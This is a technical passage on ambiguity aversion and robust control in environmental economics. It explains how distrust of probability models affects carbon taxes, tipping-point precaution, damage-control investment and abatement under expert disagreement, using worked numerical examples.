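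These multipliers hold V0 and V1 fixed, which overstates the effect in a model with many periods. Concave f also lowers V0, because a planner who avoids tipping this year still faces ambiguous gambles in later years. V1 does not change, since the model has only one threshold. Ambiguity aversion therefore reduces the loss from tipping, which offsets part of the multiplier. In the climate simulations, the carbon tax rises only slightly even when the planner is extremely ambiguity-averse.

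### Why the effect reverses at high hazards

An ambiguity-averse planner can dislike the chance of tipping more than an ambiguity-neutral planner does, yet pay less to reduce it. Lemoine and Traeger explain that wealth spent on reducing the hazard is gone if the system tips anyway, and an ambiguity-averse planner cares especially about being poor in that case. If tipping is likely and expensive to make less likely, the planner would rather keep the wealth for use after tipping than spend it on a small cut in the hazard.

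Suppose a town has wealth of 100, and a flood would destroy 60 of it. A flood wall would cut the probability of the flood by 5 percentage points, which lowers the expected loss by 3. An ambiguity-neutral council would pay up to 3 for the wall whether it cuts the probability from 10 to 5 per cent or from 80 to 75. An ambiguity-averse council with the logarithm as f would pay up to about 4.2 when the probability starts at 10 per cent, but only about 2.1 when it starts at 80. It would pay less in the second case because the flood would probably come despite the wall, and the town would then have 37.9 left instead of 40.

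The same reasoning is well established for ordinary risk aversion with trusted probabilities. *The Value of Risk Reduction*, by Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, also attributes the difficulty to the fact that paying for protection makes the outcome worse if the bad event happens. The flood wall is an example of self-protection. Self-insurance does not have this drawback because it pays off in the bad outcome. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, by Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), derives conditions under which ambiguity aversion always raises self-insurance but lowers self-protection.

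Some reversal is mathematically unavoidable. However averse the planner is, Veff equals V0 at a hazard of zero and V1 at a hazard of 100 per cent, so it falls by the same total amount for every planner. An ambiguity-neutral planner's Veff falls in a straight line. An ambiguity-averse planner's Veff falls steeply at first, so it must fall more slowly later. The multiplier is the averse planner's slope divided by the neutral planner's, and its average over all hazards from 0 to 100 per cent is exactly 1 for any f. Amplification at low hazards must therefore be offset by dampening at high ones.

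A planner who is more pessimistic about the probability of tipping thus does not necessarily take more precaution. At a hazard of 50 per cent, the planner with a coefficient of 2 acts as if the probability of tipping were 88 per cent, but will pay only 76 per cent of what an ambiguity-neutral planner would for a small reduction in the hazard. The worst-case probability is already so high that a small change in the benchmark hazard makes little difference to the planner's view of the future.

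Lemoine and Traeger find that ambiguity aversion always increases the marginal hazard effect in their climate model, because annual hazards stay far below the critical level at which it would start to reduce the effect. With an ambiguity aversion coefficient of 2 and an upper bound of 4.27°C, the critical hazard is 34 per cent, which a warming step of 0.02°C reaches only above 4.21°C. With a coefficient of 10, the critical hazard is 10 per cent, which the same step reaches at about 4.07°C. The optimal path stays well below both temperatures.

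That finding depends on dividing the decision into years. The 0.7 per cent hazard is for a single year's warming of 0.02 degrees. A planner who decided once a decade, allowing 0.2 degrees of warming each time, would start with a hazard of 7.2 per cent. A planner who made a single, final decision on whether to allow warming from 1.50 to 3.00°C would face a hazard of 54 per cent. With f and the loss unchanged and a coefficient of 2, the multipliers are 3.1 for the annual planner, 2.2 for the ten-year planner and 0.72 for the planner who decides only once. A government can revise a carbon tax every year, so the annual version is reasonable for climate policy. It is less reasonable for a decision that nobody can revise, such as releasing something that cannot be recalled. The relevant hazard is then the whole probability of disaster, and distrusting the estimate of that probability can weaken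 the case for reducing it slightly.

### Harm before and after tipping

Concave f also changes the weights that the planner puts on harm in the two regimes. An ambiguity-neutral planner weights d0 by 1 − h and d1 by h. An ambiguity-averse planner uses these weights instead:

weight on d0 = (1 − h) · f′(V0)/f′(Veff)

weight on d1 = h · f′(V1)/f′(Veff)

Harm in the tipped regime gets more weight, and harm in the untipped regime less, because f is steeper at V1 than at V0. With the exponential f, a coefficient of 2 and a hazard of 1 per cent, the weight on d1 rises from 0.01 to 0.069 and the weight on d0 falls from 0.99 to 0.931. These new weights equal the robust planner's worst-case probabilities when θ = 0.5.

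Ambiguity aversion puts more weight on the tipped regime. If an extra unit of emissions does more damage after tipping than before, the added weight makes the unit seem more harmful and strengthens the case for prevention. If the unit does less damage after tipping, the added weight makes it seem less harmful.

Lemoine and Traeger illustrate the second possibility with government debt. When a heavily indebted state borrows more, it increases the risk that investors lose faith in its solvency and demand much higher interest rates. This marginal hazard effect discourages borrowing. In October 2011, however, eurozone leaders negotiated a "haircut" on Greek debt, under which creditors would accept only part of what Greece owed them. Other indebted eurozone members that expected similar treatment would have to repay only a fraction of any new debt if investors lost faith in them too. For these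 governments, the differential welfare impact is negative, which reduces their incentive to avoid the threshold.

Ambiguity aversion enlarges this discount. Suppose V0 = 1, V1 = 0 and the hazard is 10 per cent. A government considers a loan that would cost 0.01 units of future welfare to repay in full, or 0.005 after a haircut if the system tips. An ambiguity-neutral government expects repayment to cost 0.0095. A government with an ambiguity-aversion coefficient of 2 puts a weight of 45 per cent on the tipped regime and values the cost at only about 0.0077. Its multiplier on the marginal hazard effect is 1.9, so it gives any increase in the hazard almost twice as much weight as the neutral government does. The loan still looks cheaper to it than to the neutral government unless borrowing raises the hazard by more than about 0.18 percentage points. The differential welfare impact can therefore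 make an ambiguity-averse government less cautious than a neutral one, even at a hazard well below the critical 34 per cent.

Another example is a political elite that enriches itself at its country's expense and so risks an uprising. If a successful uprising would take the elite's wealth along with its power, the elite has less reason to enrich itself further. If the elite would keep its wealth, extra money may be worth more to it after it loses power, because money can make up for some of the lost influence. The elite then has a reason to take more now, which makes the uprising more likely. As in the flood-wall problem, the elite prefers having more money in the bad outcome to making that outcome less likely.

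For climate tipping points, Lemoine and Traeger find that ambiguity aversion often lowers the optimal carbon tax through the differential welfare impact, although one would expect this impact to be positive because a stronger feedback makes each tonne of carbon dioxide more damaging. This is partly because warming lags emissions. A tonne emitted before tipping may cause the system to tip years later, and d0 includes that danger. After tipping, the danger has passed, so d1 does not include it. In some of their simulations, this danger outweighs the extra damage from stronger feedbacks, so an additional tonne is more harmful if the system has not tipped. Ambiguity aversion then lowers the tax by putting more weight on the tipped regime.

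The other part of the explanation is the shape of f. With the exponential function, the two weights always add up to 1, so the planner only shifts weight from one regime to the other. Lemoine and Traeger use a power function, for which absolute ambiguity aversion is stronger when welfare is higher, and the weights add up to slightly less than 1. The planner therefore discounts all future harm from emissions slightly, including ordinary damage unrelated to tipping. Since ordinary damage is much larger than the differential welfare impact, even a small discount on it could cancel any gain from putting more weight on the tipped regime.

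Lemoine and Traeger support this with an approximate formula in which the discount is often the larger term. The formula probably exaggerates the discount, because it includes a second-order correction in Veff but omits the matching correction in the slope of f at V1. For the exponential f with a coefficient of 2, a 1 per cent hazard and equal harm in both regimes, the formula implies that ambiguity aversion lowers the future cost of emissions by 2 per cent, but the exact weights leave the cost unchanged. With their power function at its most averse setting, and a loss chosen so that aversion times loss is again about 2, the exact reduction is under 0.1 per cent.

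This does not change the direction of Lemoine and Traeger's result or affect their carbon taxes, which they calculate by solving the full model numerically instead of using the approximation. The differential welfare impact is so small along the optimal climate path, even for an extremely ambiguity-averse planner, that they could not show it on the same graph as the other parts of the tax. The extra tax comes almost entirely from the amplified marginal hazard effects of current and future years.

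## What does robust control recommend when the pollution dynamics are uncertain?

A society can limit the harm from pollution by emitting less and by investing in damage control, such as sea walls or water-treatment plants. Lemoine and Traeger's planner cannot invest in damage control. Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2012), in *Pollution control with uncertain stock dynamics*, give a robust planner both options. They find that distrust of the model of pollution dynamics always strengthens the case for damage control but can weaken the case for cutting emissions.

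Their model has no threshold, and therefore no hazard rate. Pollution builds up gradually and does smoothly increasing damage, and because it decays naturally, the stock falls again if emissions stop. The planner distrusts the forecast of how fast the stock will grow. The model is therefore a test of the precautionary principle for a reversible problem, where precaution means lower emissions, or more spending on damage control, than an ambiguity-neutral planner would choose.

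### The model

The benchmark describes how the stock of pollution, P, changes over time:

dP = (E − mP) dt + σ dW

E is the rate of emissions, m is the fraction of the stock that decays each year, and σ dW is random noise with a variance of σ² a year. Emissions bring a benefit of A·E − E²/2, so each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the benefit peaks at E = A. Without protection, the pollution stock P causes damage of s·P² a year.

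At the start, the planner makes a single investment that cuts the damage to z·s·P², where z is between 0 and 1. Leaving all the damage in place (z = 1) costs nothing. The cost rises faster and faster as z falls, and no budget is large enough to bring z to zero. The planner then chooses emissions for the rest of time.

The planner suspects that the forecast of the stock is wrong, and so imagines an adversary who adds σv to the drift and pays the entropy penalty for doing so. For a given z, the planner picks E to maximize, and the adversary picks v to minimize, the expected value of

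∫ e^(−ρt) · [ A·E − E²/2 − z·s·P² + θ·v²/2 ] dt

Here ρ is the discount rate and θ is the robustness penalty. The last term is the penalty on the adversary, which counts in the planner's favour.

Let λ be the welfare lost if the stock were one unit larger. The planner emits until the benefit of the last unit, A − E, equals λ, so emissions are A − λ. The adversary raises the growth of the stock by σ²λ/θ. Because benefits and damages are quadratic, λ is a straight line in the stock, λ = c + g·P, and solving the planner's problem gives

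g = 4sz / ( r + √( r² + 8sz · (1 − σ²/θ) ) ), with r = ρ + 2m

c = A·g / ( ρ + m + (1 − σ²/θ) · g )

Distrust enters these formulas only through σ²/θ. A lower θ, meaning more distrust, makes the square root smaller, which raises both g and c. Each unit of pollution then seems more harmful at every level of the stock, so the planner emits less. The precautionary principle therefore always holds if z is fixed, as Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas show in their 2011 presentation of the model.

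Suppose, with invented numbers, that A = 10, ρ = 2 per cent, m = 4 per cent, s = 0.0075 and σ = 5, and that earlier investment has halved the damage, so z = 0.5. An ambiguity-neutral planner emits 5.45 − 0.05·P, and a robust planner with θ = 50 emits 3.47 − 0.058·P. If the benchmark is right, the stock settles at about 61 under the neutral planner and about 35 under the robust planner. At a stock of 60, the neutral planner emits 2.45 units a year and the robust planner emits almost nothing.

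At a stock of 60, the robust planner prepares for pollution to grow by 5 units a year more than the benchmark predicts. This is strong distrust, because about five years of data would typically be enough to detect an error that large at odds of ten to one. The model can represent only a limited amount of distrust. If θ falls below 18.75 in this example, the square root has no real value, because the penalty on the adversary is too small to stop it from driving welfare down without limit.

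### Choosing damage control as well

Once the planner can choose z, greater distrust of the benchmark always leads to more investment in damage control. Investment removes a share of the damage, and damage grows with the square of the stock. The adversary pushes the stock up, so a more distrustful planner expects a larger stock in the worst case and gains more from removing a given share of the damage.

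The effect on emissions is harder to predict because distrust now changes λ in two ways. It raises λ by making the planner fear faster growth in the stock, and it lowers λ by making the planner invest more, which reduces z and makes each unit of pollution less harmful. If the second effect is larger, the distrustful planner emits more than a neutral one. Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas prove that this happens when the planner already invests heavily in damage control and raises that investment sharply as distrust grows. Both conditions are more likely if damage control is cheap.

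They set the cost of reducing damage to a fraction z of its original level at 1/z^k − 1. A higher k makes deep cuts in damage more expensive. Going from half the damage to a quarter of it triples the total cost if k = 1 and multiplies it by 33 if k = 5. They prove that a planner facing a higher k invests less and emits less.

The table continues the invented example with θ = 50 and a starting stock of 60. For a fair comparison, the costs in each row are scaled so that an ambiguity-neutral planner would invest just enough to halve the damage. The model allows negative emissions, which mean that the planner pays to remove pollution.

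| Planner | Share of damage left (z) | Emissions at a stock of 20 | Emissions at a stock of 60 | Emissions at a stock of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-neutral | 0.50 | 4.45 | 2.45 | 0.45 |
| Robust, investment fixed | 0.50 | 2.31 | −0.01 | −2.34 |
| Robust, k = 5 | 0.43 | 3.00 | 0.95 | −1.10 |
| Robust, k = 2 | 0.34 | 3.91 | 2.21 | 0.51 |
| Robust, k = 1 | 0.25 | 5.08 | 3.77 | 2.47 |

With k = 5, the robust planner more than doubles spending on damage control, but this reduces the remaining damage only from 50 to 43 per cent. The planner still emits much less than the neutral planner. With k = 1, the robust planner spends about three times as much, halves the remaining damage, and then emits more than the neutral planner at every level of the stock.

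With k = 2, the robust planner emits less than the neutral planner up to a pollution stock of about 93 and more beyond it. Extra investment reduces the harm from an additional unit of pollution, so the robust planner cuts emissions more slowly as the stock rises. At low stocks, the fear of faster pollution growth still outweighs this effect.

The ambiguity-averse planner in the last row emits more than the neutral planner but still guards against the worst case, by spending more on protection. If the benchmark is right, the stock settles at about 79, compared with 61 for the neutral planner, yet annual damage is 11.8 units instead of 13.8. Emissions alone would therefore make the more cautious planner look reckless.

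Damage control also has an advantage over cutting emissions when the planner distrusts the model of the pollution dynamics. It removes the same share of the damage however fast the stock grows, whereas an emission cut holds down the stock less than intended if the drift is worse than forecast. The model assumes that the planner has no doubts about the investment itself. A planner who doubted that sea walls would hold would have less reason to rely on them as protection against uncertainty about the climate, and would probably shift less from emission cuts to damage control.

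### The numerical cases

In the 2011 presentation, Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas work out three cases, one for each possible pattern, with a starting stock of 100 and values of θ from 1.1 to 4.

- With k = 5, more distrust lowers emissions at every stock, which is the conventional precautionary result.
- With k = 1.8, more distrust lowers emissions when the stock is small and raises them when it is large.
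- With k = 1.5, more distrust raises emissions at every stock. They call the precautionary principle for emissions "unambiguously irrational" in this case.

Moving from the partial reversal to the full one therefore takes only a modest change in the cost function. But the model is stylized, and some features of these cases are unrealistic. The plots cover stocks of up to 4,000, forty times the starting level. With k = 5, the planner responds to the highest stocks by removing thousands of units of pollution, and nothing in the model makes removal harder than abatement. Damage control is also very powerful, and always removes more than 60 per cent of the damage in the plots of optimal investment, which cover values of k from 1 to 6. A reversal is easier to get if a single early payment can remove most of the damage.

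For the climate, the conclusion is close to the conventional one. The 2011 draft of *Pollution Control with Uncertain Stock Dynamics* (Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas, 2011) takes its climate parameters from a linear-quadratic model by Karp and Zhang and finds that a reversal is theoretically possible but "very unlikely". The published article keeps that judgement. This is plausible because climate damage comes through heat, drought, storms and rising seas at once, and no single technology protects against all of them. However, the calibration relies on the model's assumptions, including smooth damage and one pollutant that decays at a constant rate, so it cannot show how distrust of a threshold would affect emissions.

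The reversal may matter more for local pollution. A city that can filter its drinking water well can remove most of the harm from a polluted river fairly cheaply. If the city learns that its forecasts of the river's condition are unreliable, the robust choice could be to buy a better filter and be less strict with upstream factories. That reasoning counts only the harm that the filter prevents. The filter does not protect the fish, so a planner who valued them would face a higher z.

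### What the robustness penalty holds fixed

The comparison between planners depends on how we define equal distrust of the benchmark model. Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas describe one version in which the adversary incurs a penalty for distorting the model, and another in which it can distort the model without penalty up to a total limit η. They consider the limit more intuitive, because scientific evidence could suggest how wrong the benchmark might be, but they solve the version with the penalty.

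Hansen and Sargent show that, under certain conditions, the policy that is best for a given θ is also best for some budget η. Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas note that a single θ may correspond to several budgets or to none, and a single budget may correspond to several values of θ.

This matters once the planner can invest in damage control, because investment makes pollution less harmful and so reduces what the adversary gains from a distortion. In the example, the robust planner with z fixed at 0.5 prepares for 5 extra units of pollution a year at a stock of 60. The robust planner with k = 1 has the same θ but prepares for only 3.1 extra units. Investment therefore lowers the planner's worst-case forecast of pollution as well as the damage from it.

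One could object that building a sea wall does not improve the evidence about the carbon cycle. A planner with a fixed budget η would fear errors as large after investing as before, and so would give the adversary's extra pollution more weight than a planner with a fixed penalty θ does. Some of the measured substitution may therefore come from holding θ constant rather than η.

### Substitution when there is a threshold

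The tipping model in Lemoine and Traeger has no damage-control technology, but the same substitution could arise in a model that had one. An investment that makes tipping less harmful raises V1, which shrinks the marginal hazard effect by reducing the loss from tipping and, when the hazard is low, the ambiguity multiplier.

In the earlier example with a hazard of 1 per cent, a loss of 1 and an ambiguity-aversion coefficient of 2, the multiplier was 3.0. Suppose that distrust leads the planner to invest in measures that halve the loss. The multiplier falls to about 1.7, and the marginal hazard effect falls to 1.7 × 0.5, or about 0.84 times what it is for a neutral planner who has not invested. The averse planner is then willing to pay less than the neutral one to avoid tipping. They would be willing to pay the same amount if the investment cut the loss by about 44 per cent.

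Whether this can happen depends on how much of the loss people can prevent. Many measures can reduce the harm from a warmer climate, but few could replace a collapsed ice sheet or a lost forest. If a catastrophe leaves little to protect, preparation cannot substitute for prevention, and the reversal Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas found disappears. The reversal Lemoine and Traeger found at high hazards would remain, because it does not depend on damage control.

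The two reversals also differ in how the planner uses the money saved. In the pollution model, the planner spends it on damage control, a form of self-insurance, whereas the planner facing a high hazard keeps it for use after tipping. Emission cuts in the pollution model are not quite self-protection, since they do not lower the probability of a loss, but they too are a form of prevention that a planner may give up in favour of reducing the harm.

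### Timing, technology and learning

In other robust climate models, distrust of the model can change when the planner acts or which kind of investment accompanies emission cuts. *Temperature targets* studies a planner who wants to keep warming below 1.5°C and distrusts the model, which includes random climate disasters. Under deep uncertainty, the best policy is stricter now but less strict later than it would be under risk alone. One possible reason is that strong early cuts leave less warming to prevent later. Looking only at the carbon tax in a late year could therefore wrongly suggest that the precautionary principle fails.

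The best policy also depends on the kind of investment available. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2024), in *How Should Climate Change Uncertainty Impact Social Valuation and Policy?*, let a prudent planner invest in research on green technology instead of damage control. The efficient policy combines immediate emission cuts with substantial research spending, and uncertainty about technological innovation matters more than the other kinds they consider. Green technology makes future emission cuts cheaper but, unlike a sea wall, doesn't reduce the harm from each tonne, so it gives the planner no reason to regard pollution as less dangerous. The prospect of cheaper cuts later can still be a reason to postpone some of them.

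Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas also assume that the planner's distrust never fades. Their planner invests in damage control once, at the start, but can change emissions at any time, so learning could affect the choice between the two. A planner who expected to know more in ten years might want to postpone a costly sea wall and cut emissions in the meantime, which would weaken the substitution of damage control for emission cuts. The model doesn't allow that delay. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), a review, mentions a model by Rudik that combines robust control with learning about climate damage.

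The effect of distrust also depends on the cost of acting. The pollution planner can adjust emissions continuously at no extra cost, so distrust affects only how much the planner emits, not whether to act. The cash manager in the model by Azze and colleagues pays for every intervention, so distrust can widen the band of inaction. A regulator who has to pass a new law for each policy change is somewhat like the cash manager, so greater distrust could mean longer periods without intervention.

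## What if experts disagree about how much precaution helps?

In Lemoine and Traeger's tipping model, the planner may distrust the hazard but is certain how cutting emissions would change it. Under a given prior, each hundredth of a degree of warming avoided lowers the probability of tipping by a definite amount. Experts disagree about this effect as well as the hazard. One may think moderate cuts would remove most of the danger, while another may think only drastic cuts would help.

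Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, study this kind of disagreement in a model with two periods. Today the planner chooses a level of abatement, a, and pays for it out of today's income. In the future a catastrophe either happens, leaving welfare V1, or does not, leaving V0. Each expert i supplies a curve p_i(a), the probability of catastrophe at each level of abatement. The planner gives each expert a weight μ_i, follows the smooth ambiguity rule and maximizes

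u(w − c(a)) + β · f⁻¹( Σ μ_i · f( (1 − p_i(a)) · V0 + p_i(a) · V1 ) )

where w is today's income and c(a) is the cost of abatement. Berger and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of the experts' probabilities at a given level of abatement. If two equally credible experts say 10 and 50 per cent, the variance is 0.2², or 0.04. What matters for policy is whether abatement makes this number smaller or larger.

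### Two experts and one programme

Suppose that V0 = 1 and V1 = 0, and that a programme of emission cuts would leave one expert's estimate at 5 per cent and the other's at 25. Without the programme, the estimates could be 10 and 50 per cent, 20 and 40, or 30 and 30. Each pair averages 30 per cent, so the programme lowers the average by 15 percentage points in every case. The table shows how much welfare each planner would give up today for the programme, ignoring discounting. The two planners in the middle rows use the exponential f.

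| Planner | 10% and 50% become 5% and 25% | 20% and 40% become 5% and 25% | 30% and 30% become 5% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-neutral | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Aversion coefficient 2 | 0.179 | 0.150 | 0.140 |
| Aversion coefficient 10 | 0.239 | 0.150 | 0.107 |
| Maxmin | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.050 |

With a coefficient of 2, the planner acts as if the probability of catastrophe were half the logarithm of the average of exp(2p) over the estimates p. For estimates of 10 and 50 per cent, the average of exp(0.2) and exp(1) is 1.970, so the probability is 33.9 per cent. For estimates of 5 and 25 per cent, the probability is 16.0 per cent. The programme is worth the difference between these probabilities, 0.179.

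An ambiguity-averse planner gains from both the lower average risk and the reduced disagreement when the programme brings the experts closer together. If the experts start out in agreement and the programme divides them, the planner loses something by adopting it. Although both experts in the last column think the programme helps, a maxmin planner would pay only a third as much for it as an ambiguity-neutral one, because the more pessimistic expert thinks it removes only 5 points of risk.

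If aversion is mild, the value of a gamble is roughly its average welfare minus half the aversion coefficient times the variance of expected welfare across experts. This formula approximates these numbers well. With a coefficient of 2, the programme in the first column cuts the variance from 0.04 to 0.01, which adds 0.03 to the 0.15 that a neutral planner would pay. In the last column, the programme raises the variance from 0 to 0.01, which lowers what the planner would pay by 0.01.

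### Ambiguity prudence

The middle column shows no effect of distrust because the exponential f has constant absolute ambiguity aversion, so a 20-point gap between the experts does the same harm with or without the programme. If absolute ambiguity aversion instead falls as welfare rises, the gap does less harm to a planner with better prospects, so lowering every expert's estimate by 15 points has a small extra benefit.

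Economists call this property ambiguity prudence. An ambiguity-prudent person saves more when the future becomes more ambiguous, even if its average prospects stay the same. With the logarithm as f, the planner in the middle column would pay slightly more, 0.1513 instead of 0.15.

Berger and colleagues thus separate the effect of distrust into a part that comes from the planner's preferences and a part that comes from how abatement changes the disagreement. They claim that if absolute ambiguity aversion is constant, a planner abates more than a neutral one whenever abatement reduces the variance of the experts' estimates. This holds for two experts but can fail for three. Suppose experts put the probability at 5, 30 and 50 per cent, and a small programme would lower only the middle estimate, to 29. The variance falls slightly, because 30 is above the average. Yet a planner with a coefficient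 of 10 would pay only about a third as much as a neutral planner, because 87 per cent of the weight goes to the expert at 50 per cent, who sees no benefit in the programme. The reversal at high hazards in the tipping model is related, because a small cut in a hazard close to 100 per cent increases the disagreement among possible threshold locations.

Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, give a stricter condition that avoids the problem. At every level of abatement, the models that predict lower welfare must also be the ones in which further abatement raises welfare more. If abatement also has diminishing returns in each model, greater ambiguity aversion always leads to more abatement. If the ranking is reversed, so that further abatement raises welfare less in the models that predict lower welfare, greater aversion always leads to less abatement. This is because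 ambiguity aversion gives more weight to the pessimistic models, which moves the planner's choice toward the level of abatement that would be best if those models were correct.

In one example, a planner considers two climate models. In the first, emissions do no harm, so abatement wastes money. In the second, emissions can cause low or high damage, and abatement makes low damage more likely. The pessimistic model is also the one in which abatement works, so ambiguity aversion leads the planner to abate more.

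The result reverses when the more pessimistic expert thinks that precaution won't help. Suppose one expert thinks a programme would cut the probability of catastrophe from 30 to 10 per cent, and another thinks the probability is 60 per cent with or without it. A neutral planner would give up 0.10 units of welfare for the programme. A planner with a coefficient of 2 would give up only 0.062, because a distrustful planner gives more weight to the expert who thinks the programme would make no difference.

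Millner and colleagues treat which ranking holds as an empirical question, and it may be that neither does. They expect the ranking that favours abatement to hold if abatement brings the largest benefits in the worlds where people are poorest.

### When the planner pays

The effect of distrust also depends on whether people pay for protection before the danger or at the same time. Economists first studied self-protection under ambiguity in single-period models, where a person bears the cost and the possible loss together. In such models, Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, found that ambiguity aversion raises self-protection if effort reduces every possible loss probability by the same proportion. Alary and colleagues found that it lowers self-protection if effort reduces every possible probability by the same number of percentage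 points or makes the possible probabilities more spread out. Their result assumes that the loss leaves the person much poorer and that people become less averse to risk as they get richer.

The town facing a flood shows why equal reductions can discourage an ambiguity-averse planner. The town has wealth of 100, which a flood would reduce to 40, and the council measures welfare by the logarithm of wealth. One expert puts the probability of a flood at 20 per cent and another at 40, and a wall would take one percentage point off both estimates. If the council acts on a probability p, the most it will pay is

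0.01 · [ ln(100) − ln(40) ] / [ p/40 + (1 − p)/100 ]

The most a council will pay to cut the risk by one point is the welfare gained from the cut divided by the expected welfare lost by giving up one unit of wealth. The gain does not depend on the probability p. The expected loss rises with p because the town is more likely to have only 40 left, when each unit matters more. A neutral council uses the average probability of 30 per cent and will pay 0.63, while a maxmin council uses 40 per cent and will pay 0.57.

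The difference disappears if the town pays a year earlier, while its wealth is certain to be 100. Both councils will then pay 0.92, ignoring discounting. Berger (2014) generalizes this case in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*. Because the person pays before the danger arises, distrust can change the benefit of paying but not the cost.

| Effect of protection on the experts' estimates | Cost and loss in the same period | Cost in an earlier period |
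|---|---|---|
| Same proportion off each | Distrust raises protection | Distrust raises protection |
| Same number of points off each | Distrust lowers protection | No effect, or a rise if the person is ambiguity-prudent |
| Estimates move further apart | Distrust lowers protection | Distrust can lower protection |

The right-hand column assumes that absolute ambiguity aversion is constant or falls with welfare. Berger considers the last row implausible and thinks that protection will usually reduce ambiguity. That seems right for familiar measures such as a standard flood wall. It is less obvious for a new technology, because using it can add disagreement about its own effects.

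Climate policy fits the right-hand column better, because societies pay for abatement decades before most of the benefit arrives. But a society that pays for abatement by investing less in factories and roads will also be poorer later, so part of the cost still falls after a catastrophe.

Behavioural evidence suggests that ambiguity leads to less protection. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015) describes an experiment in which people without access to insurance invested more in precaution when they knew the probability of a loss than when it was ambiguous. This agrees with single-period theory, and laboratory subjects probably pay for precaution and face the loss close together in time. The experiment is weaker evidence about a government that pays a generation in advance.

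Self-insurance is simpler because it reduces the expected loss by the same proportion under every expert's model. If a sea wall halves the loss from a catastrophe, the gap between the experts' expected losses also halves. When their estimates of the probability are 10 and 50 per cent, a planner with a coefficient of 2 would give up 0.179 units for the wall, the same as for a programme that halves both probabilities. Alary and colleagues give the same explanation for their finding that ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance. They argue that putting wealth into the bad outcome narrows the range of expected welfare.

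### What the climate scientists said

Berger and colleagues test their theory on the Atlantic overturning circulation, the current that carries heat from the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere to the North Atlantic. In a 2007 study, Zickfeld and others interviewed 12 leading climate scientists about the chance that warming by 2100 would cause this current to collapse or make its collapse inevitable. They defined collapse as a loss of more than 90 per cent of its strength.

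Of the eleven scientists who gave probabilities, three gave zero for every level of warming. For 2°C of warming relative to 2000, four gave at least 5 per cent. For 4°C, three gave at least 40 per cent. For 6°C, two gave 90 per cent and two more gave at least 50 per cent. The estimates are close together at low levels of warming and spread very far apart as warming increases, so abatement narrows the disagreement.

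Some of this convergence was unavoidable. Berger and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each scientist's answers and set every curve to zero at zero warming, which forces complete agreement there. That is a reasonable assumption about this current, but it guarantees that the experts eventually converge, so the data could only show how fast. More generally, if the average probability is close to zero, every expert's probability must be close to zero too. A policy that nearly everyone expects to remove a danger will therefore always reduce disagreement once it goes far enough.

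To isolate the effect of preferences, Berger and colleagues then invented a set of experts whose curves were exactly parallel, so that abatement left the variance unchanged. Even a highly ambiguity-averse planner chose almost the same policy as a neutral one, and Berger and colleagues conclude that the structure of disagreement matters far more than ambiguity prudence. However, the invented experts disagreed much less than the real ones do about a hot world. The standard deviation of their estimates was about 6 percentage points, compared with over 30 for the real estimates at 6°C. The comparison is fairer near the model's optimal level of warming, where the average estimate is only about 6 per cent.

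### The effect on climate policy

Finally, Berger and colleagues put the scientists' curves into DICE. In this version, the world learns in 2100 whether the current has collapsed. If it has, the economy loses a further 20 per cent of output in every later year. They took the 20 per cent figure from the average size of past economic disasters and call it speculative.

One coefficient measures aversion to risk, and another measures aversion to uncertainty about which expert is right. A planner is ambiguity-neutral if the two are equal and ambiguity-averse if the second is larger. Emission cuts in the table are relative to the standard model without a catastrophe, in which the world emits 3,813 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2010 and 2100. The social cost of carbon is the damage from one more tonne, expressed in money.

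| Risk aversion | Aversion to model uncertainty | Extra cut in emissions | Social cost of carbon in 2015 | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no catastrophe | | 0% | $17.70 | 3.1°C |
| 1 | 1 | 15.3% | $20.80 | 2.89°C |
| 1 | 10 | 18.8% | $21.50 | 2.84°C |
| 10 | 10 | 42.4% | $27.00 | 2.50°C |

At a risk aversion of 1, the possibility of a catastrophe accounts for most of the extra abatement. Distrust of the experts then increases the cut from 15.3 to 18.8 per cent and raises the social cost of carbon by about 3 per cent. The planner in the last row cuts emissions by 42.4 per cent but is ambiguity-neutral, so none of that cut is precaution in the narrow sense of a response to distrust. Berger and colleagues report extra cuts of 13 to 49 per cent across their settings, which reflect both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion.

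The effect of aversion to model uncertainty grows more than proportionally with the size of the loss. With risk aversion held at 4, raising aversion to model uncertainty from 0 to 10 lowers total emissions by 1.3 per cent if the catastrophe costs 10 per cent of output, by 8.1 per cent if it costs 20 per cent, and by 19.8 per cent if it costs 30 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the precaution that ambiguity aversion adds, because a planner with risk aversion of 4 and no aversion to model uncertainty likes ambiguity rather than being neutral to it.

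In the runs by Berger and colleagues, ambiguity prudence would lower abatement, because their functions make absolute ambiguity aversion rise with welfare whenever risk aversion is above 1. Ambiguity aversion still raises abatement overall at every setting they report, because the experts disagree much less when the world stays cooler.

### Doubts about damages and about costs

Experts can also agree on the probability of a catastrophe but disagree about how bad it would be. Berger and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion then always raises abatement, provided absolute ambiguity aversion does not rise with welfare. Each expert's expected loss is the shared probability times that expert's estimate of the damage, so abatement that lowers the probability brings the expected losses closer together.

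Uncertainty about the cost of abatement leads an ambiguity-averse planner to abate less, because the more the planner abates, the more depends on who is right about that cost. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a news release from the publisher KeAi, describes a climate-economy model by Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang that combines several sources of ambiguity. Without ambiguity, the best policy cuts emissions by 51.5 per cent relative to business as usual. Aversion to ambiguity about how strongly the climate responds to emissions raises the cut to 56.9 per cent, and aversion to ambiguity about damages raises it to 54.1 per cent. Aversion to ambiguity about the cost of abatement lowers it to 48.8 per cent.

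In this calibration, doubts about damages add 2.6 points to the emissions cut and doubts about costs remove 2.7, so the two would roughly cancel. Doubts about the climate's response add 5.4 points. If the effects are additive, a planner with all three doubts would cut emissions by about 5 points more than a neutral one.

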